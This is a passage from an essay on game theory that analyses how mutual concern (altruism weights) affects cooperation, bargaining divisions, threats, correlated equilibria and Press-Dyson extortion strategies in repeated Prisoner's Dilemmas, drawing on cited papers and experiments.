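With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann cooperates only if the weight α she places on Ben's payoff is at least (1 + q)/(4 − q), where q is the probability she assigns to Ben cooperating. This threshold rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as q rises from 0 to 1, so the more confident Ann is that Ben will cooperate, the more she has to care about him to cooperate herself. With α = 1/2, she cooperates if q is below 2/3 and defects if it is above. Ben's reputation for kindness can therefore hurt him, because it makes Ann more confident that she can safely defect.

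Hashidate works through an example with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, where each player's α is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. In the only symmetric equilibrium, players cooperate if their α is above about 0.49, and about 57% of them do. Nobody randomises, but two players who meet don't know which side of the cutoff the other is on. If their α values are independent, both cooperate about 33% of the time, only one gives way 49% of the time, and both defect 18% of the time. The players also can't find this equilibrium by reacting to each other's latest behaviour. If they expect 50% to cooperate, about 64% do, and if they expect 64%, only 50% do.

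When fear is larger than greed, trust has the opposite effect. Hashidate's example is the Stag Hunt case above with 2 subtracted from every payoff and weights spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Players all cooperate if they all expect cooperation and all defect if they all expect defection, so the same payoffs and the same amount of concern can lead to either result.

Hashidate then argues that cooperation is fragile because players who doubt their own beliefs will act on a more pessimistic view of the other's altruism. This makes sense in a Stag Hunt, where a pessimist has less reason to cooperate. But in the paper's numerical example, with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, the cutoff falls as q falls, so pessimism should make players more willing to cooperate.

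The paper also appears to contain an error about players who know each other's altruism. Under Proposition 3.1, when fear is larger than greed, a player cooperates for certain if the other's altruism is low. But two selfish players defect, as the paper states elsewhere and a direct comparison of the payoffs confirms. The formula for private altruism above comes from the same comparison and doesn't rely on the proposition.

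### Replacing the contest with a shared signal

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α = 1/2 for both players, Ann and Ben could avoid the contest by tossing a coin to decide who gives way. Once the coin lands, neither gains by ignoring it, because each unequal outcome is an equilibrium. The coin rules out mutual cooperation as well as mutual defection, so each averages (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75, slightly less than the 3.83 they average in the mixed equilibrium.

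They can do better with a signal that keeps each player partly in the dark. Suppose a device picks mutual cooperation half the time and each unequal outcome a quarter of the time, then privately tells each player only their own action. Each averages

½ × 4.5 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 2.5 = 4.125.

Neither player can gain by disobeying the device. If it tells Ann to defect, she knows that it has told Ben to cooperate, so she gets 5 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating. If it tells her to cooperate, the chance that it has told Ben the same is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and she averages 3.83 whether she cooperates or defects. If the device put more than half the weight on mutual cooperation (and split the rest evenly between the unequal outcomes), Ben would be likely enough to cooperate that Ann would do better by defecting when told to cooperate. With a weight slightly below half, she would do strictly better by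 following either signal.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) maps the versions of Chicken in which a norm of following a shared signal is rational. Subtracting 1.5 from each of Ann and Ben's utilities gives the payoffs in the paper's standard example, so the two games have the same structure.

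The signal ends the contest over who gives way on each occasion, but Ann and Ben can still disagree about how to set the device. Suppose it picked mutual cooperation 44% of the time, Ann defecting alone 34% of the time, and Ben defecting alone 22% of the time. Both would still be willing to follow it and would still do better than in the mixed equilibrium. But Ann would average 4.23 and Ben 3.93, so she would prefer this device and he would prefer the even one.

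## Does an agreement to cooperate end the contest over the division?

A shared signal kept Ann and Ben from both defecting, but each still had a favourite setting for the device. Binding agreements leave the same kind of dispute. If two players can sign a contract that a court will enforce, neither has to worry that the other will break it, and they can reach any outcome on the Pareto frontier, but they still have to choose one. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that games with contracts and voluntary commitments tend to have large sets of Nash equilibria, so being able to sign a contract doesn't settle its terms.

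In standard bargaining theory, the terms of a deal depend on the fallback, which is what each player gets if the talks fail. A player who loses less from failure can hold out for more. If the players can influence the fallback, they have a reason to compete over it, even when both expect to reach a deal.

### Nash's rule for sharing the gain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can gain by collaborating in more than one way, such as an employer and a labour union. Neither can affect the other without the other's consent, so the fallback is fixed. If t₁ and t₂ are the players' utilities at the fallback, Nash's solution is the available outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

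(u₁ − t₁)(u₂ − t₂).

Nash derives this rule from a few conditions. No other outcome should be better for both players than the one chosen. If their situations are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Changing the units of utility should not change it either, because doubling all of one player's utilities leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

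To prove this, we can choose units so that both gains equal 1 at the outcome with the largest product. No available outcome can have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) on its edge. If every outcome in the square were available, the first two conditions would make (1, 1) the solution. Removing the extra outcomes doesn't change the solution, by the third condition.

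In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't show that Bill got the better deal, since each person's units are arbitrary.

If Bill and Jack can also pay each other, and we treat the same numbers as dollars, Nash's rule gives them equal profits. Bill then keeps the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack, so the total gain rises from $17 to $18. Bill pays Jack enough to leave each of them $9 better off.

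### Threats before the division

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extends the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Anbarci, Rong and Roy describe the model in two steps. The players first announce, simultaneously, what each will do if they disagree. They then make simultaneous demands, and each receives what they demanded if the demands are compatible. Both know that these threats will shape the settlement, so each chooses a threat with that effect in mind.

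Suppose Ann and Ben have a joint project, and only Ann has a choice. She can run it normally, which gives them $5 each, or wreck it, which gives her $2 and Ben nothing. If Ann is selfish and they don't negotiate, she runs it normally, because $5 is more than $2.

Now suppose Ann can bind herself to wreck the project unless Ben agrees to a deal, and either can pay the other. The fallback becomes (2, 0). The project is worth $10 in total if Ann runs it normally, so they have a gain of $8 to share. Each gets $4 on top of the fallback, so the settlement is (6, 4). Ann runs the project normally and Ben pays her $1. She never carries out the threat and the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but Ben would have been better off if they had never negotiated.

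This model is right only if Ann can commit to her threat. Kalai and Kalai quote a distinction by the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten between variable threats, where each player can commit to a way of retaliating, and fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without a deal. If nobody can enforce Ann's threat, the natural fallback is (5, 5), the result of what she would actually do, and Ben has no reason to pay. The threat would also fail if they could not make payments, because (5, 5) is the only outcome on the frontier.

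### The common part and the competitive component

With side payments, there is a simple way to find the best threats. The players agree to whatever produces the largest total, M, and then pay each other so that both gain equally over the fallback. If t₁ and t₂ are now the fallback payoffs in dollars, the first player ends up with

M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2,

and the second with M/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2. The first player therefore wants a threat that makes the difference between the fallback payoffs as large as possible, and the second wants to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, even though both players are negotiating a deal that will benefit them.

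Kalai and Kalai build this into a general formula. Let A be the first player's payoff in a cell of the table and B the second player's. They split the game into two:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

Kalai and Kalai split a two-player game into a common part, in which both players always receive the same payoff, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player's settlement is the highest payoff in the common part plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the competitive part. They call this sum the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

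*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the value with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each vendor chooses to sell at the airport, which has 80 customers a day, or at the beach, which has 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
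|---|---|---|
| **First at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second makes $100. Their largest total is $680, when the first vendor has the beach to itself, so the common part is worth $340 to each. In the competitive component, going to the beach is best for both, which gives the first vendor $100 and the second −$100. Adding the two parts gives a value of $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. The first vendor therefore takes the beach, makes $600, and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

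In this example, each player's best threat is to do what they would selfishly do without an agreement, but in Ann and Ben's project, Ann's best threat is something she would not otherwise do.

Kalai and Kalai show that their value is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that an extra action can never reduce a player's value. They argue that it is natural for an arbitrator to reward players, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options. That seems reasonable when the extra action is selling hot dogs in a new place, but less appealing when it is wrecking a project, because Ann then gets a larger share for being able to do damage.

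In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give a formula for dividing gains among any number of players, which matches the coco value when there are two players. The formula requires binding agreements, side payments, and players who care only about average amounts of money. Kohlberg and Neyman don't claim that people actually divide gains this way.

### Equal concern leaves the settlement unchanged

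Suppose the two players put the same weight α on each other's material payoffs. Their utilities are A + αB and B + αA. What follows is our own derivation, not Kalai and Kalai's. Half the sum of the utilities is

(1 + α)(A + B)/2,

and half the difference is

(1 − α)(A − B)/2.

Giving weight α to the other player's payoff multiplies the common part of the game by 1 + α and the competitive part by 1 − α. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the best strategies. So for every α below 1, the players choose the same joint action and threats as selfish players would.

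The material division is also the same. A payment of one dollar from Ben to Ann raises her utility by 1 − α and lowers his by 1 − α, so the players can still transfer utility one for one. Nash's rule then gives them equal gains in utility over the fallback. If their material gains are d₁ and d₂, this means d₁ + αd₂ = d₂ + αd₁. For any α below 1, that is true only if d₁ = d₂.

In Ann and Ben's project, the calculation looks like this:

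| α | Common part: normal, wreck | Ann's competitive component: normal, wreck | Settlement in utility | Settlement in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| 1/2 | 7.5, 1.5 | 0, 0.5 | 8, 7 | 6, 4 |
| 0.9 | 9.5, 1.9 | 0, 0.1 | 9.6, 9.4 | 6, 4 |

At α = 0.9, Ann values the extra dollar at only 0.1, but she still threatens to wreck the project to get it. Caring about Ben makes her less willing to spend time arguing for a larger share, since arguing takes up her afternoon whether or not it works. But she loses nothing by making a binding threat if Ben gives in, and he does, because the dollar is also worth only 0.1 to him.

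At α = 1 the competitive component disappears. Both players are then indifferent among all threats and all divisions of the $10, so the theory no longer determines a division.

The result depends on side payments. Without them, the frontier consists of the two outcomes in which the vendors separate and the lotteries between them. Under Nash's rule, selfish vendors would toss a coin for the beach, and the first would average $420 and the second $140. But giving the beach to the first vendor instead of the second raises the first's profit by $360 and lowers the second's by only $120, so once α is above 1/3 both vendors prefer that the first have it. The second vendor then makes $80, which is less than the $100 it would make without any agreement. With side payments, it would get $240 at any α below 1.

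### Threats that a caring player would not carry out

All of this assumes that a threat is binding. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, who therefore has to make them plausible enough to work.

Ann's threat to wreck the project is harder to carry out if she cares about Ben. If he refuses to pay and she wrecks it, her utility falls from 5 + 5α to 2, a loss of 3 + 5α. That loss is 3 if she is selfish (α = 0) and 5.5 if α = 1/2. If she can't bind herself to the threat, Ben should expect her to run the project normally whether or not she cares about him.

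However, Ben's own concern makes him easier to frighten. Suppose he thinks there is a chance p that Ann will carry out the threat if he doesn't pay. Paying costs him 1 − α in utility, and a wrecked project would cost him 5 + 3α. He pays if

p > (1 − α)/(5 + 3α).

If Ben is selfish, Ann's threat works only if he thinks the chance that she will carry it out is above 1 in 5. At α = 1/2, the chance only has to be above 1 in 13. Mutual concern therefore makes Ann's threat less believable, but it also reduces how likely Ben must think it is that she will carry it out.

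Some threats are credible from a selfish player but not from a caring one. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, Ann can decline to act, which leaves both players with nothing, or give up $1 so that Ben gets $3. If Ann is selfish, she will decline unless Ben pays her. They settle on a payment of $2, which leaves each with $1.

If Ann can't commit to declining and her α is above 1/3, this bargain fails. She values Ben's $3 more than her own $1, so she will give up the $1 even if he doesn't pay her. Ben can therefore refuse to pay and still receive the $3. They still reach the largest total, but Ann loses $1 and gets none of it.

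Concern for the other player can also make promises more credible. Pollak notes that two selfish spouses can support each other through small, repeated setbacks because each expects the favour to be returned. This doesn't work for a setback like permanent disability, because the disabled spouse may never be able to return the favour. An altruistic spouse has a reason to keep the promise anyway. So when commitments aren't binding, concern weakens the threats players use to fight over shares and strengthens some of the promises that make joint gains possible.

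### When one bargainer cares more

Concern for the other player changes the division only when it is unequal, because equal concern weakens both players' interest in a larger share to the same extent. We again did the calculations below ourselves, using Nash's 1950 rule.

Suppose Ann and Ben divide a total of 1 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann has α₁ = 0.2 and Ben is selfish. If Ann's share is x, her utility is x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.8x and Ben's is 1 − x. Nash's rule maximises

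(0.2 + 0.8x)(1 − x),

and the answer is x = 0.375. With α₁ = 0.5, the product is (0.5 + 0.5x)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0. Ann gets nothing, although she still values her own dollars twice as much as Ben's.

This happens because Ann would lose her own share if they failed to agree, and she also cares about Ben losing his. Dividing her utility by 0.8, which Nash's rule allows, gives x + 0.25. Under the rule, she therefore gets the same share as a selfish player who starts 0.25 below Ben, and equal gains require x + 0.25 = 1 − x.

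If both players care, with weights below 1, Ann's share is

½ + ½[α₂/(1 − α₂) − α₁/(1 − α₁)],

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1.

| Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where both players care a great deal and almost equally, but the one who cares slightly more gets nothing. At high weights, neither player minds much how they divide the total, but both badly want to avoid failure, so a small difference in concern determines the division.

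These shares are extreme partly because of the assumption that each dollar is always worth the same to its owner. If a share m is instead worth √m to its owner, as in the earlier example with a curved frontier, Ann gets about 40% at α₁ = 0.2 and 28% at α₁ = 0.5 when Ben is selfish. She still does worse than a selfish player would, but she no longer loses everything.

A threat to destroy value works best for the player who cares less about the other's loss. In the project that Ann can wreck, equal concern gave a settlement of (6, 4). If Ann is selfish and Ben gives her payoff a weight of 0.2, the settlement is (7, 3), and if the weight is 0.5, it is (10, 0). If Ben is selfish and Ann gives his payoff a weight of 0.2, the settlement is (5, 5), and her threat gains her nothing even though it is binding.

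Pollak's work on altruism between spouses is consistent with this, but Pollak asks which divisions could be the settlement under at least one fallback, and uses only how each spouse ranks the divisions. Nash's rule gives a single settlement, and needs a specific fallback and a numerical measure of each player's utility. As we saw, a spouse's altruism rules out only divisions that give that spouse more than they want, so the more altruistic spouse can still end up with the smaller share.

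Research on families also suggests that affection doesn't end the contest. Pollak describes a change in British child allowances in the late 1970s that moved money from husbands to wives. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales found that two-parent families then spent relatively more on women's and children's clothing. If husbands and wives had agreed completely about how to spend their money, it should have made little difference which of them received it. The finding fits bargaining between spouses who care somewhat about each other, but it would also fit selfish bargaining, so we can't infer from it how much they cared.

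Altruists can do better when bargainers compete for partners. Suppose a randomly chosen player proposes a division and needs only some of the others to agree. In a model of this kind, the most altruistic player gets the highest material payoff if the players are patient enough. A likely reason is that an altruist accepts less than a selfish player would, so proposers prefer to include the altruist. The altruist may get less from each deal but takes part in more of them. This advantage shrinks as players become still more patient, and vanishes if they don't mind waiting at all. With only two bargainers, the proposer has no choice of partner, so accepting less has no such benefit.

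### Why talks fail at a cost to both

So far the players have always reached a deal, and their conflict of interest has affected its terms without wasting anything. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why rational agents would fight if some deal would be better for all of them. His answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for war. Although the essay is about advanced AI systems, the answer applies to anyone who maximises expected utility. It identifies three main causes: private information, an inability to commit, and commitments that turn out to be incompatible. The examples below use our own numbers to show how concern affects each one.

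Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose Ann can make one final demand for a share of $100. If Ben refuses, she gets nothing and he gets his outside offer, if he has one. There is a 1 in 4 chance that he has an offer worth $40, and only Ben knows whether he does. If both are selfish, Ann can demand $60, which Ben will accept either way, or demand practically everything, which he will accept only if he has no offer. The second demand earns her about $75 on average, so she chooses it. One time in four, Ben refuses, and they end up with $40 between them instead of $100.

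If both have the same weight α, Ben accepts less because he values Ann's share. She can safely demand 60/(1 − α) dollars, up to the whole $100. Below that limit, the safe demand gives her a utility of 60 + 100α. The risky demand gives her 75 + 10α, so the safe demand is better once α is above 1/6, and the talks then never fail. At α = 1/4, for example, Ann demands $80 and Ben accepts $20, even if he has an offer of $40. Their concern for each other prevents the costly conflict, but Ann's share is still four times Ben's.

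Ben could also prevent the failure by proving what his offer is worth. Clifton notes that being able to prove such facts is sometimes enough to lead everyone to disclose them, since silence looks like weakness. But an agent may be unable to prove the relevant fact without revealing something the other side could exploit.

**Inability to commit.** In the earlier territorial dispute, the two countries could avoid war by holding a lottery. Clifton points out that the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it. A selfish country that loses gets nothing by conceding, whereas war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, so either would fight.

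Now suppose each country adds α times the other's material payoff to its own. If the first country loses the lottery, conceding is worth 100α and fighting is worth 40 + 20α, so it concedes if α is at least 1/2. If the second loses, it concedes if 100α is at least 20 + 40α, meaning α is at least 1/3. At α = 1/2, both countries would therefore accept the result without anyone to enforce it, though each would still rather win the territory.

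*Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2018) uses the example of a demand game in which two players each ask for between 0 and 100 cents. If the requests add up to 100 cents or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of requests that adds up to exactly 100 cents is an equilibrium.

This remains true at any non-negative α, even α = 1. If Ben asks for 40, Ann does best by asking for 60. Asking for less would waste money without giving Ben any more, and asking for more would leave both with nothing. Concern does remove one bad equilibrium, in which both players ask for all 100 cents and get nothing. A selfish player can't gain by changing their request alone, whereas a caring player would rather ask for nothing and let the other have the dollar. But concern doesn't determine which of the many exact splits the players choose.

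If Ann and Ben have to commit to their demands without knowing what the other will ask for, they can easily clash. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben will ask for 40 cents and a 20% chance that he will ask for 60. Asking for 60 would give her 48 cents on average, while asking for 40 would guarantee her 40, so if she is selfish, she asks for 60. If Ben is also selfish and has the same beliefs about her, he asks for 60 too, and they both get nothing.

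With equal concern, asking for 60 gives Ann an expected utility of 48 + 32α, and asking for 40 gives her 40 + 44α. She switches to the smaller request only when α is above 2/3. If both then ask for 40, they avoid the clash but leave 20 cents unclaimed.

Better ways to make commitments would help the two countries honour their lottery, but Clifton argues that they don't solve this third problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Greater credibility could even make things worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often. Clifton suggests agents could make their commitments conditional, so that if their demands prove incompatible, they move to a second bargaining procedure before anyone carries out a threat.

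## Can a player in a repeated game force the other to take less?

Two players who expect to meet again can enforce a deal without a contract, because each can make their future behaviour depend on what the other does now. But they can enforce many different deals this way, including very unequal ones.

### Why repetition leaves the terms open

Suppose for now that Ann and Ben are both selfish. They repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Both follow a rule called grim, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If Ann cheats, she gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). She can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so she gains nothing overall by cheating if δ is at least 1/2. The threat to defect forever is credible because mutual defection is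 an equilibrium of the single round.

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains that economists often use this critical value of δ to predict behaviour, expecting less cooperation when the value is higher.

The same threat can enforce other arrangements. Suppose Ann and Ben repeat a three-round pattern in which both cooperate for two rounds and Ann alone defects in the third. Ann averages about 3.67 per round and Ben averages 2. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. When δ is above about 0.74, Ben does better to follow the pattern, even in the rounds where he gets nothing, because mutual defection would give him only 1 per round. The reverse pattern, in which Ben averages 3.67 and Ann averages 2, is equally stable.

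Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them in the 1950s, before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than the other could hold them down to. In this game, a selfish player can always get at least 1 by defecting. The stable divisions on the Pareto frontier therefore range from just under 4.33 for Ann and just over 1 for Ben to the reverse.

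Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a long game with a known end can support roughly the same range of outcomes as one that never ends, if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

Repetition gives selfish players a way to cooperate, but it also turns a game with one equilibrium into a bargaining problem.

### How extortion works

Under grim, both players have to expect the same arrangement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal relationship between the two scores alone. Let s_X be Ann's average payoff over a very long game and s_Y be Ben's. Ann can choose a number χ, the extortion factor, and play so that

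s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

With χ = 3, Ann gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point that Ben gains. She only has to remember the last round and randomise with the right probabilities. Press and Dyson give this example:

| Last round | Ann's payoff above P, minus 3 times Ben's | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
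| Only Ben cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, we can count Ann's last action as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. Her chance of cooperating next differs from that number by exactly 1/26 of the value in the middle column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the number is 1 and her chance of cooperating again is 22/26. Over a long game, these differences must average zero, since she can't keep cooperating more and more often. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which is the equation above with χ = 3. This is true whatever Ben does, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help him.

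If Ben always cooperates, Ann ends up defecting in 4 rounds out of 11. She averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If he always defects, she soon defects for good, and both then get 1 per round. Ben can raise his own score only by raising Ann's by three times as much, so if he cares only about his own payoff, his best reply is to cooperate every time.

A larger χ gives Ann more, but her score can't go above 13/3 (about 4.33). As χ grows, Ben's reward for full cooperation falls towards 1, which he can get by defecting, so Ann has to leave him more than that. The smallest value, χ = 1, treats the players equally. One such strategy is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

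Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. The first adjusts its play to raise its own score, without considering that Ann might change her strategy. In their simulations with χ = 5, such opponents always ended up giving Ann the most she could get, about 3.94, and kept about 1.59 for themselves. Some learning algorithms for AI agents are designed to shape opponents in a similar way. The second kind realises that Ann can change her strategy, and may refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. The game is then like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing works only if Ann is still paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, Ben only hurts himself by holding out. Extortion therefore depends on Ann's commitment to her strategy, just as threats in bargaining depend on commitment.

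### Two extorters, and an opponent who cares

If Ben also extorts with a factor of 3, Ann's gain above P must be three times Ben's and Ben's must be three times Ann's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. They get 1 each when they could have had 3 each, so incompatible demands again lead to a conflict that leaves both worse off.

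This also makes extortion hard to sustain in a population, since extorters end up defecting against each other and more cooperative strategies can take over. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues on these grounds that extorters would not dominate evolution.

Suppose Ben cares about Ann instead of extorting her, so that his utility is s_Y + αs_X. Ann's rule makes their scores rise together, so he still does best by cooperating fully, and he has more reason to do so than if he were selfish. Compared with mutual defection, full cooperation raises his utility by 0.91 if he is selfish and by 2.27 if α = 1/2, because he then also values Ann's gain. His concern prevents the damaging conflict, but he still gets 1.91 while she gets 3.73.

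Ann's own concern for him can stop her from extorting him. She values extortion at 3.73 + 1.91α and mutual cooperation at 3 + 3α, so she prefers extortion only if her α is below 2/3. The threshold is the same in a single round, because extorting a cooperator amounts to exploiting him in some rounds and cooperating with him in the rest.

### People often refuse

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Thirty faced an extorting program, with χ equal to 3 or 1.5. The other thirty faced a "generous" program, which also tied the two scores together but gave the student the higher score whenever the two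 players fell short of full cooperation.

| | Extorting programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation over all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who cooperated fully in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students who refused to cooperate in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |
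| Program's average earnings per round | 19.2 and 20.8 cents | 23.5 and 23.7 cents |

The extorting programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory guarantees. They would have earned more than the generous programs if the students had maximised their own income, but they earned less. The students lost money too when they refused to cooperate. Against the stronger extorter, cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents.

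The students may have needed more time to learn that full cooperation paid best. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants also said equality had affected their decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the extorting programs always opened by defecting and the generous ones by cooperating. Students were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the program had just cooperated, so the opening defection may have contributed to the gap.

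Inequality aversion can explain the refusals, but concern of the α kind can't, because it makes giving in more attractive. Against an extorter with χ = 3, each point that Ben gains widens the gap between him and Ann by 2. If he subtracts k from his payoff for each point of the gap, he prefers mutual defection whenever k is above 1/2. The general threshold is 1/(χ − 1), so a greedier extorter provokes refusal at a lower k.

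Human extorters also do badly unless extortion is part of an equilibrium or can win them a bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorters who could win a €10 bonus earned less from the game itself than generous players did. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative, and the bonus more than made up for their losses.

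Having more power also helps a player force the other to take less. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* includes a treatment in which one player could have their partner replaced. Among these stronger players, extorters earned 27.1 cents and the rest earned 22.1 cents. The extorters' partners earned only 16.1 cents, but they cooperated at least as much as other partners did. The players chose whether to extort, so the comparison may partly reflect who they were paired with. Still, the result fits bargaining theory, in which a player with a worse fallback accepts a smaller share.

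### What concern does to punishment

Extortion and grim both depend on a willingness to defect when the other player doesn't comply. Suppose Ann and Ben both have weight α and threaten permanent mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3α per round to each, cheating is worth 5 once, and mutual defection is worth 1 + α. Cooperation is stable if

δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α).

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/7 as the players' concern for each other rises from α = 0 to α = 1/2. This concern seems to make cooperation much easier to sustain, because it reduces the temptation to cheat and makes mutual defection more painful.

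But the formula applies only if the players would carry out the threat. Above α = 1/4, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the single round, so permanent mutual defection can't be an equilibrium of the repeated game either. At α = 1/2, it would give each player 1.5 per round, while either player could get at least 2.5 by always cooperating.

For α between 1/4 and 2/3, another possible punishment is for the player who cheated to give way forever while the other defects. Neither player gains by deviating, because this repeats one of the unequal equilibria of the single round. The players also know from earlier play which of them should give way. With this punishment, the patience needed is (2 − 3α)/(5 − 5α).

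| α | δ needed if both would defect for ever | Would they carry it out? | δ needed if the cheat gives way for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Yes | The cheat would refuse |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | They are indifferent | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.14 | No | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | No | 0.10 |

At α = 1/2, losing the harsher threat raises the patience needed for mutual cooperation from 0.14 to 0.20. Selfish players would need 0.50, so concern still makes cooperation easier to sustain in this game.

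However, concern for the other player also makes more unequal divisions stable. A selfish Ben won't accept less than 1 per round on average, because he can get that much by defecting. But at α = 1/2 he gives way to a player who always defects, even if he gets nothing in every round, so he can no longer hold out for a better share. The stable divisions on the frontier now range from 5–0 to 0–5.

### When altruists are too soft to enforce a deal

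In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. They also argue that altruism often makes people exploitable, which can lead family members to act in ways that leave everyone worse off.

In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) works out when this reluctance outweighs the weaker temptation to cheat. In the model, two people repeatedly choose how much to give each other. A gift of size a is worth a to the recipient and costs the giver c(a). In a single round, a person with concern weight α gives until the marginal cost equals α. (Nakao writes the weights differently, but the result is the same.) If either cheats on a more generous arrangement, both return to these single-round gifts forever.

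For example, let c(a) = a⁴, so small gifts are almost no burden to the giver. Selfish people give nothing in a single round, so a cheat loses the whole benefit of the relationship. They can sustain the gifts with the largest total benefit if δ is at least 0.25. People with a little concern for each other (α = 0.1) still exchange gifts during the punishment and keep about 60% of the relationship's benefit. Because this punishment is milder, they need a δ of about 0.36 to sustain the best arrangement.

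The result depends on the cost function. Nakao finds that concern always makes cooperation easier if c(a) = a². The two-action Prisoner's Dilemma lacks this effect at low α because players can't give a little during the punishment. They keep defecting until α reaches 1/4. Nakao also follows Bernheim and Stark in assuming that players punish by returning to the single-round equilibrium. Harsher punishments might restore cooperation if people were willing to carry them out.

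*The socially optimal level of altruism* (Povey, 2011) allows such harsher punishments. People take turns having the chance to harm someone else for a smaller benefit to themselves, and society can deter them by directing later harms at offenders. Concern for others reduces the temptation to do harm, but it also makes people less willing to punish and less afraid of punishment that benefits someone else. Povey finds that when concern is high but not complete, some harm still occurs however patient people are. This is partly because the benefit can be almost as large as the harm, so anyone who cares about others even slightly less than about themselves can be tempted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, by contrast, the temptation disappears at α = 2/3.

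Nakao also cites some evidence from lending schemes in which borrowers share responsibility for repayment. Guinnane attributed the failure of such a scheme in nineteenth-century Ireland to close ties that made threats against defaulters less believable, and Ahlin and Townsend found a similar pattern in Thailand. But these studies don't test altruism directly, since closely connected borrowers may differ from others in many ways.

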